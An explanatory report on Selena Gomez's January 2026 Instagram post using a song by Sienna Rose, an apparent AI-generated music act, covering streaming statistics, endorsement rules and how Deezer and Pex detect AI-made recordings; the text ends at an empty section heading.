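# Selena Gomez's use of a song by the AI singer Sienna Rose in January 2026

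## Sienna Rose, streaming charts and AI-made music

On 12 January 2026, Selena Gomez posted photographs from the Golden Globes on Instagram, set to "Where Your Warmth Begins", a song by an act called Sienna Rose. Within days, music magazines and news outlets reported that Rose was probably not a person and that generative AI had produced her recordings. The song disappeared from the post the same week.

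Gomez, born in Texas in 1992, became known as a teenager in the Disney Channel comedy *Wizards of Waverly Place*, and since 2021 she has starred in the television series *Only Murders in the Building*. She has recorded pop music throughout her career, and her best-known songs include "Come & Get It" (2013) and "Lose You to Love Me" (2019), which reached number one in the United States. In January 2026 she had more than 400 million followers on Instagram, more than any other woman. The A.V. Club's *The hottest neo-soul artist on Spotify doesn’t exist*, which appeared two days after the post, put its likes at 1.3 million, about one for every 300 followers. More people certainly saw the post, since most people scroll past without liking what they see.

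### The singer as listeners met her

Most listeners came across Rose on Spotify, the largest music-streaming service, where her profile called her an "anonymous neo-soul singer". Neo-soul is a style from the 1990s that combines older soul music with R&B, jazz and hip-hop, usually with a slow tempo and prominent vocals. The profile also praised her voice as "tender, expressive, and deeply emotional". A longer version of the biography, on the events site Mood's *Sienna Rose* page, also mentions a debut project called *Velvet Embrace* and the influence of 1960s soul. It doesn't name a home town, producer, band or teacher.

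Sienna Rose became known for three songs, "Into the Blue", "Safe With You" and "Where Your Warmth Begins". The last of these is the sixth of nine tracks on *The Shape of Tenderness*, which Album Blitz's *Sienna Rose* page dates to 2025. Other tracks on the album include "Hands That Hold Me True" and "Carry Me Through the Quiet", and the longest track is only 33 seconds longer than the shortest.

According to Consequence's *An AI Artist Has Three Songs in Spotify Viral 50*, Rose was first presented in September 2025 as a pale redhead with an acoustic guitar, soon became a brunette, and found an audience as a Black woman singing R&B. Whoever ran the account then removed the older albums from Spotify, but the earlier versions came to light because copies stayed up on other services, including Tidal.

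Reports differ on whether Rose had any social media accounts. *The Mystery of Sienna Rose*, from the Indonesian news site VOI, says she had none. *Is your new favourite singer AI?*, a Straits Times report reprinted in Malaysia's *The Star*, says her Instagram account had been deactivated and repeats the BBC's description of it as a string of hazily lit headshots. iMusician, a music distributor, describes fuller Instagram and TikTok feeds, with videos of Rose posing and lip-syncing to the songs, photographs supposedly from her childhood, and a clip in which she answers the claim that she does not exist with the words "I feel real". The most likely explanation is that accounts came and went and reporters looked at different times. The platforms had not verified the accounts, so some of this material may come from people unconnected to the music.

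VOI also mentions a blue check mark on her Spotify profile. In January 2026, that mark meant only that somebody had claimed the profile through Spotify's tools for artists. Spotify introduced its badge for performers it has vetted and found to be human in spring 2026, as CBS News reported in *Spotify's new badge identifies human artists, as AI music floods in*.

### When the catalogue began

Sources differ on when Sienna Rose debuted. VOI dates her debut to the single "Light on My Skin", released on 9 February 2024. The Star also places it in 2024, without naming a record. Other accounts begin with a six-song EP in September 2025.

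The earliest traceable recordings date from September 2025, when "Into the Blue" came out. According to The Star, the BBC counted at least 45 tracks uploaded between 28 September and 5 December, or about two every three days. Consequence counts ten albums between September and December. VOI lists only two singles, three EPs and an album since September, probably because it counted what remained on Spotify after the clear-out.

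VOI's sentence is nearly the only evidence for the 2024 single. Some coverage in January 2026 described the argument over Rose as already about a year old, which would fit an earlier start, but it cited no recording from before September 2025. The 2024 date could also be a mistake. Streaming services display the release date that the uploader supplies, and they sometimes put songs by two artists with the same name on one profile, though nobody has shown that either led to an error here. The single may be real, but it is unconfirmed, and the catalogue that Gomez and other listeners heard dates from the autumn of 2025.

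### From a prompt to a finished song

AI-generated music here means recordings whose voice and instruments come from a generative model rather than from performers. It doesn't include a singer correcting her pitch with software or a producer using AI to clean up an old tape. Many cases fall in between, and Spotify told the BBC, in a statement The Star repeats, that "it's not always possible to draw a simple line".

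The best-known services for making such music are Suno and Udio, both American. The user types a short description, such as "slow neo-soul ballad, warm female voice, soft piano, brushed drums", and can either paste in lyrics or let the service write them with a language model like those that power chatbots.

The description and the lyrics then go to a music model trained on a very large number of recordings paired with text about them. From these it has learned which sounds tend to go with which words, and which sounds tend to follow others. Neither company has published its full design, but similar research systems generally work on compressed audio, in which a short code stands for each small slice of sound. Some of these systems produce the codes one after another, choosing each to fit the text and everything generated so far. Others start from random noise and refine the whole passage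 in many steps until it resembles music that fits the description. A decoder then turns the codes back into a sound wave.

The model produces a complete recording, often in under a minute, with verses, a chorus, backing instruments and a lead vocal that no one sang. It generates the voice and accompaniment together rather than composing a tune first and adding a synthetic vocal afterwards, so the "singer" is a pattern in the output. The same prompt may produce a different voice the next time, which is a problem for anyone who wants a catalogue that appears to be by one person. Suno has a feature that carries the vocal style of one song over to the next.

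A person still writes the prompts, listens to the results and discards most of them. Suno returns two versions for each request, and the user can request more, up to the subscription's limit, extend a song that ends too soon, or regenerate a weak verse without changing the rest. Spotify does not take uploads directly from individual musicians, so someone then sends the finished file to a distributor, a company that delivers recordings to Spotify, Apple Music, Deezer and other services for a fee or a share of the income. None of this requires a studio or the ability to play an instrument, so one person with a subscription could easily make 45 tracks in ten weeks. Which tool Rose's operators used is not publicly known.

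The remaining work is to invent the performer. According to RouteNote, another distributor, a project like Rose's can include an artist name, a visual identity, album artwork, a genre, a backstory, a Spotify profile and social media posts alongside the recordings. The result is usually called an AI artist, but "AI act" is more exact. It means an artist name, image and catalogue that are presented as a performer and operated by people behind the scenes, with AI-generated recordings. Somebody presumably decided to change Rose from a redhead to a brunette to an R&B singer while watching which version drew listeners.

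In the summer of 2025, a supposed rock band called The Velvet Sundown had gone through the same cycle of popularity and suspicion as Rose. As Michigan Public (2025) recounted, a man who claimed to belong to the band spoke to reporters about its use of AI, then admitted that he had made up the connection; the band later acknowledged in its Spotify biography that AI had composed and voiced all of its music. Breaking Rust, a country act, had spent weeks on one of Spotify's charts by the time Rose arrived there, according to Consequence.

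Spotify has since adopted a narrower term, "AI Persona." Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) reported in August that badges with this label would start to appear in mid-September. Spotify's *AI Persona Badging* page defines an AI Persona as an artist whose photorealistic, human-looking identity is AI-generated, and says the music may be entirely human-made. The badge therefore describes only the artist's identity, whereas an act counts as an AI act only if its recordings are also AI-generated. Under the same policy, Spotify doesn't recommend AI Personas unless a listener has shown an interest, for instance by following one. Neither the badge nor the recommendation rule was in place in January 2026.

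### Monthly listeners and the Viral 50

Nearly every report on Rose leaned on two measures of popularity, and both are easy to misread.

The monthly listeners figure appears at the top of a Spotify artist page. Spotify's *Understanding your listener and follower stats* defines listeners as the unique listeners who stream an artist's tracks in a given period. The "month" is a rolling 28 days, according to Soundcharts, a music-data firm. Every 28-day window contains four of each weekday, so one day's figure can be compared fairly with the next. A person who plays a song forty times in that window is counted once, the same as a person who hears it once.

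A monthly listener need not have chosen the song. Proton, a company that distributes electronic music, explains that the figure includes plays from radio mode, playlists made by other people, and autoplay, which continues the music after a listener's own selection ends. The Star quotes a TikTok user who came across Rose's music this way. She had been listening to the British soul singer Olivia Dean, and when her playlists ended, Spotify continued with AI acts. Spotify gives artists and their teams a separate, smaller statistic for deliberate listening, called monthly active listeners. Rose had a little under three million monthly listeners in mid-January. Headphonesty's *A Breakout Pop Artist Went Viral With 2.7 Million Fans* (2026) called them fans, but the figure doesn't measure that. Some surely were fans, while others may have heard one song in the background and never learned the singer's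 name.

The Viral 50 was a Spotify chart of songs that were spreading fast, with global and national editions. According to Spotify, a song's place on its viral charts depended on whether its plays had recently risen, how often people shared it, and how many people had recently discovered it. The company never published the exact formula, as HipHop-N-More's *Spotify Discontinues Viral Charts; Releases Statement* (2026) noted when Spotify retired these charts in May 2026.

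All three criteria concern change, so a song could rank high on the Viral 50 with a modest audience. Suppose one song goes from 2,000 plays a day to 40,000 within a week, mostly from new listeners, while an established hit stays level at a million. The first song has grown twentyfold and is a natural candidate for the viral chart, even though the hit still has 25 times as many plays and belongs on the chart of most-streamed songs. Rose's songs were like the first one. "Into the Blue", her most popular, had passed five million plays by mid-January, The Star reported, which averages out at about 45,000 a day since its release. The biggest hits on Spotify get several million a day.

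The A.V. Club wrote that Rose had three songs in "the Spotify top 50", which a reader would take to mean three of the fifty most-played songs on the service. The songs were on a different chart, the United States edition of the Viral 50, as Consequence reported.

The method also left the viral charts open to manipulation. RouteNote explains that a burst of shares or automated plays could lift a song more easily there than on a chart of total streams, and that several AI-generated tracks had reached the viral charts in the months before Spotify withdrew them. This weakness is a reason to treat a Viral 50 placing as weak evidence of popularity, but it is not evidence that anyone inflated Rose's figures.

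### Deezer and the screening of uploads

The numbers in the Rose story came from Spotify, but the main technical finding came from Deezer, a French competitor with roughly ten million paying subscribers, a small fraction of Spotify's total. Since January 2025, Deezer has checked the music it receives with an AI detector, software that looks for traces left in a recording by music-generating models. It has labeled AI-made music on album pages since June 2025, and it keeps those tracks out of its algorithmic recommendations, according to Headphonesty.

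Deezer's detector flagged many of Rose's songs and albums, and the company told TechRadar (*We think it’s vitally important to be transparent with listeners*) and other outlets that her music was AI-generated. In January 2026, listeners who looked up Sienna Rose could find a warning on Deezer, while Spotify showed her biography and a blue check mark.

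## What Gomez posted, and whether it was promotion

The Golden Globes took place in Beverly Hills on Sunday 11 January 2026. Gomez was nominated for best actress in a television comedy for *Only Murders in the Building*, and she walked the red carpet with her husband, the record producer Benny Blanco, as American Top 40's *Selena Gomez & Benny Blanco Have Glamorous Date Night At Golden Globes* (2026) described.

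Gomez probably posted the photographs on Monday 12 January. The Star gives that date, but its text comes from The Straits Times in Singapore, where it was already Monday morning when the ceremony began in California, so the date would also fit a post made late on Sunday night in California. The A.V. Club, an American site, published on Wednesday 14 January and placed the post "two days ago", after the ceremony, which makes Monday the likely date in American time too. It called the post a photo dump, meaning a batch of casually chosen pictures. *A rose is a rose* (Liebergall, Merritt and colleagues, 2026), in Morning Brew's newsletter for 15 January, called it a carousel, Instagram's term for one post with several images that the viewer swipes through.

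On Tuesday 13 January, X user Ahmed (@big_business_) wrote that an AI artist named Sienna Rose had three songs in "the Spotify top 50" and that he was "pretty sure nobody knows it's an AI artist". He added that Gomez had just posted one of the songs for the Golden Globes. The music site Stereogum reproduced his post the next day. The A.V. Club's mistake about the chart may well have come from Ahmed's post, since the A.V. Club's writer had learned of Rose from social media that same day and used the same phrase.

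Rolling Stone, Consequence, Stereogum and The A.V. Club picked up the story on Wednesday 14 January. Rolling Stone published before Consequence and Stereogum, since both cite its article. Stereogum added that speculation about Rose had begun the previous year and that Gomez's post had revived it.

### When the song disappeared

The song was gone from the post by the time Stereogum published its article, which refers to "yesterday's announcement" that Bandcamp, an online music shop, was banning AI music. Liebergall and colleagues date that announcement to Tuesday 13 January, so the song was removed no later than Wednesday the 14th.

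The earliest time the song could have been removed is harder to establish. Ahmed was pointing people to it on Tuesday, apparently while it was still attached. Consequence says only that the track went "this week around the same time that questions surfaced" about whether Rose existed. It was most likely removed between Ahmed's post on Tuesday and Stereogum's article on Wednesday, which would mean it accompanied the photographs for roughly one to two days. No report gives an hour. The A.V. Club doesn't mention the removal, perhaps because its writer had looked at the post before the change.

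Consequence attributes the removal to "Gomez or her team", but none of these articles quotes either of them on it. A song can also stop playing on Instagram because its owner withdraws it from the platform or a license lapses. Nobody reported either happening to "Where Your Warmth Begins", and the timing makes a deliberate edit much more likely. It is less clear what that edit shows about Gomez's knowledge of the singer.

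The photographs very probably stayed up. Stereogum and The Star both say that the song was removed *from* the post, which implies that the post still existed. However, TechRadar refers to "a post that was later removed", and Agustin (2026), in *Sienna Rose and the AI that fooled our ears*, a column for the Philippine Inquirer, mentions a post "which she has since taken down". Gomez could have removed the song first and deleted the photographs later. But The Star's article cites a BBC report of 17 January, so it is at least three days newer than Stereogum's, and it still describes a post without its song. TechRadar and Agustin were more likely using loose wording than reporting a second removal.

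IBTimes UK's *Is Sienna Rose an AI Singer?* also wrongly says that Gomez used the song in an Instagram story. Stories are a separate format that normally disappears after 24 hours, so one posted on Monday would have expired on Tuesday without anyone removing the song. The error may have arisen because Gomez did use stories after the ceremony. The Fashion Spot's *Selena Gomez Shares a Sweet Moment With Miley Cyrus at Golden Globes* (2026) shows one, unrelated to Rose, in which she reshared a fan account's picture of herself and Cyrus at the event.

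Gomez shared the song after the Golden Globes, so any account that puts the post before the event is also wrong. Her pictures came from the event, and The A.V. Club places the post after it. The post contained photographs, not a video. The closest accounts all describe photographs, and according to an Instagram help page, users can't add music to carousels that contain videos, though the company may have changed that rule since.

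### How a song gets onto a photo post

For years, Instagram offered music only on stories and on Reels, its short videos. It then let users add up to 90 seconds of a song to single photos in the main feed, as Hootsuite's *Instagram Launches Music in Feed* reported at the time. It added music to photo carousels in August 2023, according to *How To Add Music To Photo Carousels on Instagram* (2023), a guide from the music distributor Symphonic.

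The user selects the pictures and any filters, then taps "Add music". Instagram's help page lists three ways to find a song: a "For you" list of suggestions, a section for browsing, and a search bar. The user then chooses which part of the song to play. So a person can search for a singer's songs, or can take one that the app suggested without looking into who made it. Nobody has reported how "Where Your Warmth Begins" was chosen, or whether Gomez chose it herself.

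The songs come from a library that Instagram licenses from labels and distributors. Companies that deliver independent musicians' recordings to Spotify can usually deliver them to Instagram too, which is presumably how Rose's song got there. A license lets users play the recording in their posts but doesn't show that a human sang it. Wavel AI's *How to Add Your Own Music to Instagram Post* explains that the selection also varies with the user's country and account type.

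Instagram automatically shows the song's title and the artist's name in small type near the top of a published post, beside or below the account name. Tapping this credit opens a page for the song, with other posts that use it. While the song was attached to Gomez's photographs, anyone who noticed the credit could learn that the singer was called Sienna Rose and find more of her music from there.

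How many did so is unknown, and the number can't be worked out from the 1.3 million likes that The A.V. Club reported. Those likes show that the post was widely seen, but they belong to the whole post, and most people who liked it were presumably responding to pictures of Gomez at an awards show. According to My Mobile India's *Instagram Lets Users Add Music to Carousel Photo Posts*, the song plays only when somebody opens the carousel or swipes through it, so a person who liked the first picture while scrolling past might not have heard it. Others had their phones on silent. The likes also kept accumulating after the song was gone.

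An account holder can easily change or remove the music on a published Instagram post, and VEED's *How to Add Music to an Instagram Post, Reel, or Story* covers this as a routine task. The pictures, likes and comments remain. This is consistent with the closest reports, which describe the same photographs without the music.

### Four meanings of "promotion"

Gomez used a Sienna Rose song as the soundtrack to a post. Saying that she "promoted" the artist could also mean that she named or tagged her, recommended her in words, or took money for the post, but none of these has been established.

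Nobody disputes that Gomez used the song. Her post put Rose's music in front of an enormous audience and suggested some approval, since people don't normally set their photographs to songs they dislike. Symphonic recommends adding other musicians' songs to a carousel to "show off your impeccable taste". Still, the choice of a song is weak evidence of enthusiasm for the performer. A person may pick a song because it is slow, because its title suits the occasion, or because it was near the top of the suggestions. The A.V. Club's subheading called the post "a casual co-sign", which is about right, although the article itself was harsher.

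**Naming or tagging the artist.** Rose's name was on the post only because Instagram puts a credit on every song from its library. A poster adds a tag by hand, separately from the music, and it links to the tagged person's account. Gomez could have tagged the Instagram account @siennarosely for at least part of this period, since TechRadar embedded a video from it. The A.V. Club, Stereogum and Consequence mention no tag.

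**Recommending her in words.** The same three articles quote no caption about Rose, which is some evidence that Gomez didn't write one. The A.V. Club was criticizing Gomez for giving an AI act a platform, and praise from her would have been the strongest thing its writer could quote. Gomez did express enthusiasm in writing that week. The Fashion Spot reported that she put "looove" and a sun emoji on the picture with Miley Cyrus.

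No source reports that Gomez was paid to use the song. The lack of reports is weaker evidence about a payment than about a caption, because everyone can see a caption but a payment can be private. Labels do pay people with large followings to add songs to their posts, but there is no evidence of such a deal here, and the sums make it improbable. IBTimes UK cites an estimate that Rose's songs earned about £2,000 a week in royalties, which would cover little of the fee for someone with more than 400 million followers.

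### The American test for an endorsement

A definition from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the country's law against deceptive advertising, helps to separate these cases. The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) define an endorsement as a message that advertises or promotes a product and that its audience would probably take as the view or experience of somebody other than the advertiser. A song can count as a product. The guides are the agency's interpretation of the law and don't have the force of law. This report uses them only for their definition, as nobody has suggested that Gomez broke any rule.

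Under the FTC's definition, an endorsement is an advertising message that the audience is likely to take as reflecting the endorser's own opinion or experience. The FTC's staff take "advertising message" to mean a message by or on behalf of a marketer.

The second part doesn't require any words. In one of the guides' examples, a famous golfer hits golf balls in a television advertisement without speaking, and this counts as an endorsement of the balls. If the manufacturer hires the golfer to post the video on social media, the paid post is also an endorsement as long as viewers can readily identify the brand from the video or a tag. In another example, a developer pays a student to play its new video game on a live stream. The student never explicitly recommends the game, but the FTC treats visible enjoyment as an implied recommendation.

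Under the first part, even glowing praise may not count as an endorsement. In one example from the guides, a dog owner buys a more expensive food with her own money and tells her followers that it has made her dog's fur softer and shinier and is well worth the price. Her praise is not an endorsement because her only connection to the manufacturer is as a customer. The same praise would be an endorsement if she had received the food through a marketing program whose members agree to write reviews.

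Under these examples, whether Gomez's post was an endorsement depends almost entirely on whether anyone behind Rose's music had arranged it. If they had paid her, the post could have been an endorsement even without a caption or a tag, because the song was playing, its credit identified it, and many viewers would have assumed that she liked it. She would then ordinarily have had to disclose the payment. If nobody had paid her or arranged anything with her, the post does not meet the definition, and it would not have met it even if she had called Rose her favorite singer. There is no evidence of an arrangement, so there is no basis for calling the post an endorsement in the FTC's sense.

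Most people who said that Gomez endorsed Rose were using the word in its ordinary sense, in which an endorsement can be unpaid. The FTC's staff acknowledge this wider dictionary meaning, which covers a recommendation or an expression of approval or support. Whether Gomez endorsed Rose in this sense depends on how much approval a soundtrack expresses.

The FTC staff guidance has a useful comparison about clothes. If a person posts a picture of herself and tags the brand of her dress, the staff consider that an endorsement, even if she writes nothing about the brand. If she wears the same dress in a picture taken at a restaurant and doesn't tag it, she probably hasn't endorsed the brand, because she isn't making any claim about the clothes. When the FTC revised its guides in 2023, two commenters objected that not every tag is an endorsement, and the agency agreed and changed its wording to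 say that tags "can be" endorsements.

The song in Gomez's post falls between the two dresses. It was part of the setting, like the dress at the restaurant, and the pictures were about her evening. But viewers could see the singer's name, while an untagged dress comes with no name, and a song is more noticeable than most things in the background of a photograph. The untagged dress is still the closer match, because Instagram supplied the name and, as far as any report shows, Gomez did nothing to draw attention to it.

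Gomez promoted Sienna Rose in the sense that she gave one of Rose's songs a very large audience for a day or two. A viewer could fairly have concluded that she liked the song. There is no evidence that she recommended the singer or was paid to advertise her.

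## How Sienna Rose was identified as AI-generated

People who called Sienna Rose "AI" could have meant that a generative model produced her recordings, that the woman in her pictures didn't exist, or that no human took part in the music. These claims need different evidence. The recordings are almost certainly AI-generated, at least the ones known to have been tested. The woman probably doesn't exist. A human almost certainly took part, because somebody had to release the songs and decide how to present them.

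### A singer with no past

Many people first noticed how much music Rose had released, at least 45 tracks in ten weeks. The BBC's *The mysterious singer with millions of streams* (2026) remarked that even Prince would have struggled to match her. This alone doesn't prove that she is AI-generated, since a human singer could release a large backlog all at once. But a backlog implies years of earlier work, and nobody has found any trace of it. Headphonesty found no interviews, live performances or on-the-record comments from collaborators, and nothing verifiable from before she appeared on Spotify. LaineyGossip asked whom she had ever opened for and why nobody had come forward to say they knew her.

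In September 2026, eight months after news outlets around the world had called Rose a probable fake, RouteNote still knew of no verified performer who had claimed the voice. The BBC had said she might be a real singer in a contract dispute who was recording under a pseudonym. Some musicians do hide their identities, including the London producer Burial, who released two albums before he confirmed his name in 2008. A pseudonym could explain some silence, but that explanation becomes less convincing as time passes and the attention grows.

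The change in her pictures from a redhead to a brunette to a Black R&B singer is better evidence, though a human singer could still have recorded the songs. The pictures that Consequence found on Tidal, where the deleted albums stayed up, can't all show the same woman. A mix-up between artists with the same name could look similar, since Spotify moves misplaced albums to another profile when it corrects such an error. But two or three unknown singers called Sienna Rose would all have had to appear in the same autumn, which is hard to believe. The more natural explanation is that somebody invented the faces and settled on the one that worked best.

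### The woman in the videos

The "I feel real" video on the TikTok account @siennarosely had 2.3 million views when TechRadar checked, although the account had 3,867 followers.

Viewers found faults in this and other clips. iMusician's *Sienna Rose and the Growing Conversation Around AI Artists* describes a video in which a painting on the wall behind Rose changes while she performs. In another, the writing on her jersey dress makes no sense. Her mouth often opens without forming the words of the song. Wikipedia's article on Rose, drawing on Melas's (2026) NBC News report on listeners' reactions, *Is Sienna Rose AI-generated?*, lists hair that moved unnaturally, teeth that merged together and fake numbers on clothing. TechRadar's writer picked out a clip of Rose on a podcast with no name and a host nobody recognized, whose eyes wandered.

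AI video tools often produce such errors because they generate what a scene should look like without keeping track of each object in it. The errors tend to appear first in lettering and backgrounds. Video compression or a beauty filter can smear hair and teeth, which could explain some of the faults, but neither would change the content of a picture on a wall.

Some TikTok users said they had found the source of one clip, a video of a real woman. According to them, somebody had kept her movements and surroundings but replaced her with a synthetic person. iMusician reported this without confirming it. If it is true, the woman wasn't Sienna Rose and may not have known about the clip.

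The platforms hadn't verified the accounts, so a stranger could have made the videos to profit from the attention, and flaws in them wouldn't then be evidence about whoever released the songs. The album artwork reaches streaming services together with the music, so it does come from whoever released the songs, and iMusician noticed that Rose's appearance was inconsistent there too. This inconsistency and the three personas make it likely that no such woman exists, but they don't prove it, and no one has published a forensic analysis of the images.

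### What Deezer said

The technical evidence became public on 14 January, when Rolling Stone reported Deezer's confirmation that it had detected and flagged many of Rose's albums and songs as AI. Stereogum quoted the statement the same day but found a warning on only one album in her Deezer catalogue, whose title it gives as both *Honey On The Moon* and *Honey On The Money*. The warning read "This album includes tracks detected as AI-generated", but the album also featured Let Babylon Burn, a Norwegian act whose biography mentions "AI-enhanced creativity". Let Babylon Burn's music, rather than Rose's, might therefore have triggered the warning.

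Deezer also used the word "many" in its statement to the BBC, published on 17 January. It later told TechRadar that "the majority of Sienna Rose's albums" on the service were "detected and clearly tagged as AI-generated". By then the warnings had evidently appeared on more than one album. These reports don't explain the change. Deezer may have added tags after journalists asked about her, or its detection results may have taken time to reach the album pages.

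TechRadar's article went further than the statement it quoted. It said that Deezer had flagged "all of her content" and that the music was "completely AI-generated", but the statement referred to a majority of her albums, and Deezer's tag indicates only that an album includes AI-generated tracks. Wikipedia's article says that Deezer was "certain" that Rose was AI-generated and cites the BBC, but that word doesn't appear in the version of the BBC's article that a Fijian broadcaster republished on 19 January.

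### How a music generator leaves a trace

Deezer's researchers have published much of their method. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) focused on the decoder, the part of a music generator that turns compressed codes back into sound, rather than on AI-like melodies or lyrics. They took 25,000 existing songs and compressed and rebuilt each one using several decoders in nine configurations. Because the copies had the same music and file quality as the originals, a program could tell them apart only by learning what a decoder does to a recording. The best version of the program was right 99.8% of the time.

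*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), by the same three researchers and Kamil Akesbi, explains where the decoder's marks come from. A decoder starts with relatively few values for each second of music and must produce 44,100 or 48,000, the usual rates for digital audio. It does this through a series of upsampling layers that each multiply the number of values. A layer usually inserts zeros between the values it receives, then runs a short filter over the result to fill the gaps.

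When a layer inserts zeros into a signal, copies of the signal's spectrum, a graph of how much energy it has at each frequency, appear at regular intervals at higher frequencies. The spectrum of the values inside a decoder usually has a large spike at zero hertz, because their average is rarely zero, and each copy repeats that spike.

If a layer receives 1,000 values a second and outputs eight times as many, its output can represent frequencies up to 4,000 hertz, which is half the new rate. The peak at zero then also appears at 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 hertz. In general, a layer that multiplies an input rate of *f* by *k* produces peaks at 0, *f*, 2*f* and so on, up to half the new rate. The filter that follows is usually too crude to remove them all because it is only a few values long.

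The next layer then copies the whole pattern, including the peaks. Meta's Encodec, a widely used decoder, has layers that multiply the number of values by 8, 5, 4 and 2, for a total of 320. At 48,000 values a second, its peaks are 150 hertz apart, with 161 of them from zero to the top of the range. *MUSEBENCH* (2026), a later benchmark for AI-music detectors, reports regular ripples of this kind in Encodec's output even when the input test signal had a flat spectrum.

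The positions of the peaks depend on how the decoder is built, not on the music it learned from. The Deezer researchers trained one design four times, on three music collections, using one collection twice with different random starting points. The peaks appeared in the same places every time. A company therefore can't remove them just by training its model on better recordings. Generators with different decoders can also have different patterns. Gabriel Meseguer-Brocal, one of the researchers, told the BBC that the errors have a "unique signature" that Deezer can use to work out which software made a song.

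To find the peaks in a song, the researchers average its spectrum over the whole track. Notes and words change, so averaging blurs them into a fairly smooth slope, but the decoder's peaks remain because their frequencies stay the same. The researchers subtract the slope and keep roughly the range from 5,000 to 16,000 hertz, where the melody interferes less. They then use a simple statistical model to check whether the remaining peaks match those of a generator. Deezer's head of research, Manuel Moussallam, said in a summer 2026 TechRadar interview, *What we're really fighting is people scripting computers*, that his team had started with more complicated methods and then found that it "didn't actually need a big AI to detect AI songs".

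### How far to trust a flag

In the tests on commercial generators, this method detected every track from version 3.5 of Suno and correctly identified 99.97% of the human recordings as human. In the tests on openly available decoders, it correctly identified 99.87% of them. It detected only about 40% of the tracks from an older version of Udio that was not in its training data.

Altering the audio can also defeat detectors. When Afchar and his colleagues randomly shifted the pitch of their test tracks by up to two semitones, the share of Encodec copies their first detector caught fell from nearly all to about 1%. Saving the tracks as low-quality AAC files reduced detection almost as much. In both cases, the detector still classified more than 99% of the human recordings correctly. It seems to treat music as human unless it finds a trace of a decoder, so these weaknesses mostly let AI music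 through and can't easily explain why Deezer flagged Rose's songs.

A later paper, *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026), tested Deezer's published method on songs from version 5 of Suno. That version came out in September 2025, the month of Rose's earliest traceable recordings. Deezer's method was almost perfect on unaltered tracks but missed nearly all of them after random changes of speed. The paper's own version, designed to recognize the pattern of peaks even when it moves, performed much better on the altered tracks, but it still needs new training for each generator.

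Dugelay and colleagues, who include two Deezer researchers, warn that wrongly flagging a human musician's work as AI-generated can do irreparable harm to the musician's income and reputation. They want people to review a detector's results before anyone acts on them. A recording can also contain traces of AI without being entirely AI-generated, since a band might add just one synthetic instrument. Moussallam said that strong markers of AI were starting to spread in human work, and that Deezer's tool couldn't yet tell whether the voice or the instruments carried them. For the same reason, Afchar and colleagues caution against reading a detector's score as a "percentage of AI content".

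The published error rates don't apply directly to Rose, either. According to the researchers' code page, *AI-Music Detection* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, 2025), the paper's method is only one component of Deezer's working tool, whose results can differ considerably. In its statements on Rose, Deezer gave no list of flagged songs and no scores. It also had a commercial interest in the subject, since, according to iMusician, it offers the tool for license to other streaming services. However, Deezer has published enough of its research for others to check the principle behind the tool.

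### The hiss is something else

Listeners relied mainly on what they heard. The BBC described a "telltale hiss" in "Under the Rain" and "Breathe Again" and attributed it partly to the way generators refine white noise into music. It then wrote that this quirk allows Deezer to flag AI songs. That seems to be a misunderstanding, because Meseguer-Brocal says later in the same article that the errors his team measures are "not perceptual".

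Hiss spreads its energy over a wide range of frequencies, while Deezer looks for narrow peaks in the spectrum. The researchers subtract the smooth part of the spectrum, which removes most of a steady hiss. The test could therefore pass a song that hisses and flag one that sounds clean.

Listeners can sometimes hear the artifacts that AI audio generation leaves. *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis* (2020) describes audible tones that come from upsampling layers, and *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* mentions that the copied peaks can sound like hiss. But hiss alone is poor evidence of AI generation, because old tape and cheap microphones also produce it. Some producers even add it to make a new recording sound old, which would suit a singer whose biography refers to 1960s soul. The BBC's other audible clues, such as bland lyrics and uneven drum patterns, also occur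 in plenty of human music.

### Why many flagged songs count for more than one

Suppose Rose is a human singer who made 45 tracks without any AI, and that a detector wrongly flags 0.13% of human tracks, the error rate in the experiment with openly available decoders. If those errors happen at random, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.9987⁴⁵, or about one in 18, so a single flag in a large catalogue would be weak evidence. The chance of two or more false flags is about one in 620, and the chance of three or more is about one in 33,000. If Deezer flagged "many" of her songs, random error is not a plausible explanation.

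This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but songs by one artist usually have a lot in common. If the singer cleaned up every recording with the same noise-removal software, and that software left peaks like those of a music generator, the detector would flag her entire catalogue for one reason, and 45 flags would be little more evidence than one. If one human singer in a thousand worked this way, the chance that a human singer's whole catalogue would be flagged would be at least one in a thousand, however many songs it contained. Nobody has published the real proportion.

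On 29 January, Handy (2026), in *Our AI Song Detector confirms Sienna Rose is AI-generated music*, reported a test by Pex, a company that identifies recordings for rights holders. Pex tested "Into the Blue", "Hold Me Where I Mend", "Breathe Again", "Falling Slow" and "Where Your Warmth Begins". Its detector labelled all five "Made by AI" and predicted Suno as the model each time. A second detector makes a shared cause of error less likely, especially because this one also predicted the generator. The Pex test is also the most direct evidence about the recording in Gomez's post, because she used "Where Your Warmth Begins", which none of Deezer's quoted statements mentions by name.

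Pex sells the detector, and the article is in effect an advertisement for it. Pex claims "high accuracy" but gives no error rate or scores, and it doesn't say how it chose the songs or whether it tested any human recordings for comparison. The two companies' tools may also respond to the same trace, so they could make the same mistake. For that to happen here, though, some ordinary studio software would have to leave a pattern on all five songs that Pex's detector mistook for Suno's. A music generator is a much more plausible source, and it fits with the pace of releases and the missing singer.

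### How much a person may have done

According to TechRadar, some listeners thought Rose was a real person who used AI to make her music, while more believed she was entirely AI-generated. The writer favored the second theory and thought Deezer's statement had set it "in stone". But Deezer's detector analyzes sound, so it would give the same result whether Rose was a real woman who generated her songs with Suno or did not exist.

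It also cannot show that the songs had no human author. Moussallam told TechRadar that Deezer doesn't know whether the person behind a flagged song wrote the lyrics. Suno's users can also upload their own recordings, so a song with a synthetic voice can start as a recording of a person singing. Xania Monet, an AI R&B act that became popular in 2025, performs lyrics written by Telisha Jones, and MusicRadar attributes part of the act's success to her "100% human lyrics". Let Babylon Burn, which shares an album with Rose, also claims to use self-written lyrics.

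No one has made a comparable claim about Rose, and nobody outside the project knows who or what wrote her lyrics. Even if the songwriting was automated, an operator would still have had to set up the artist account, arrange distribution and remove the albums that showed the earlier faces.

### Who runs Sienna Rose

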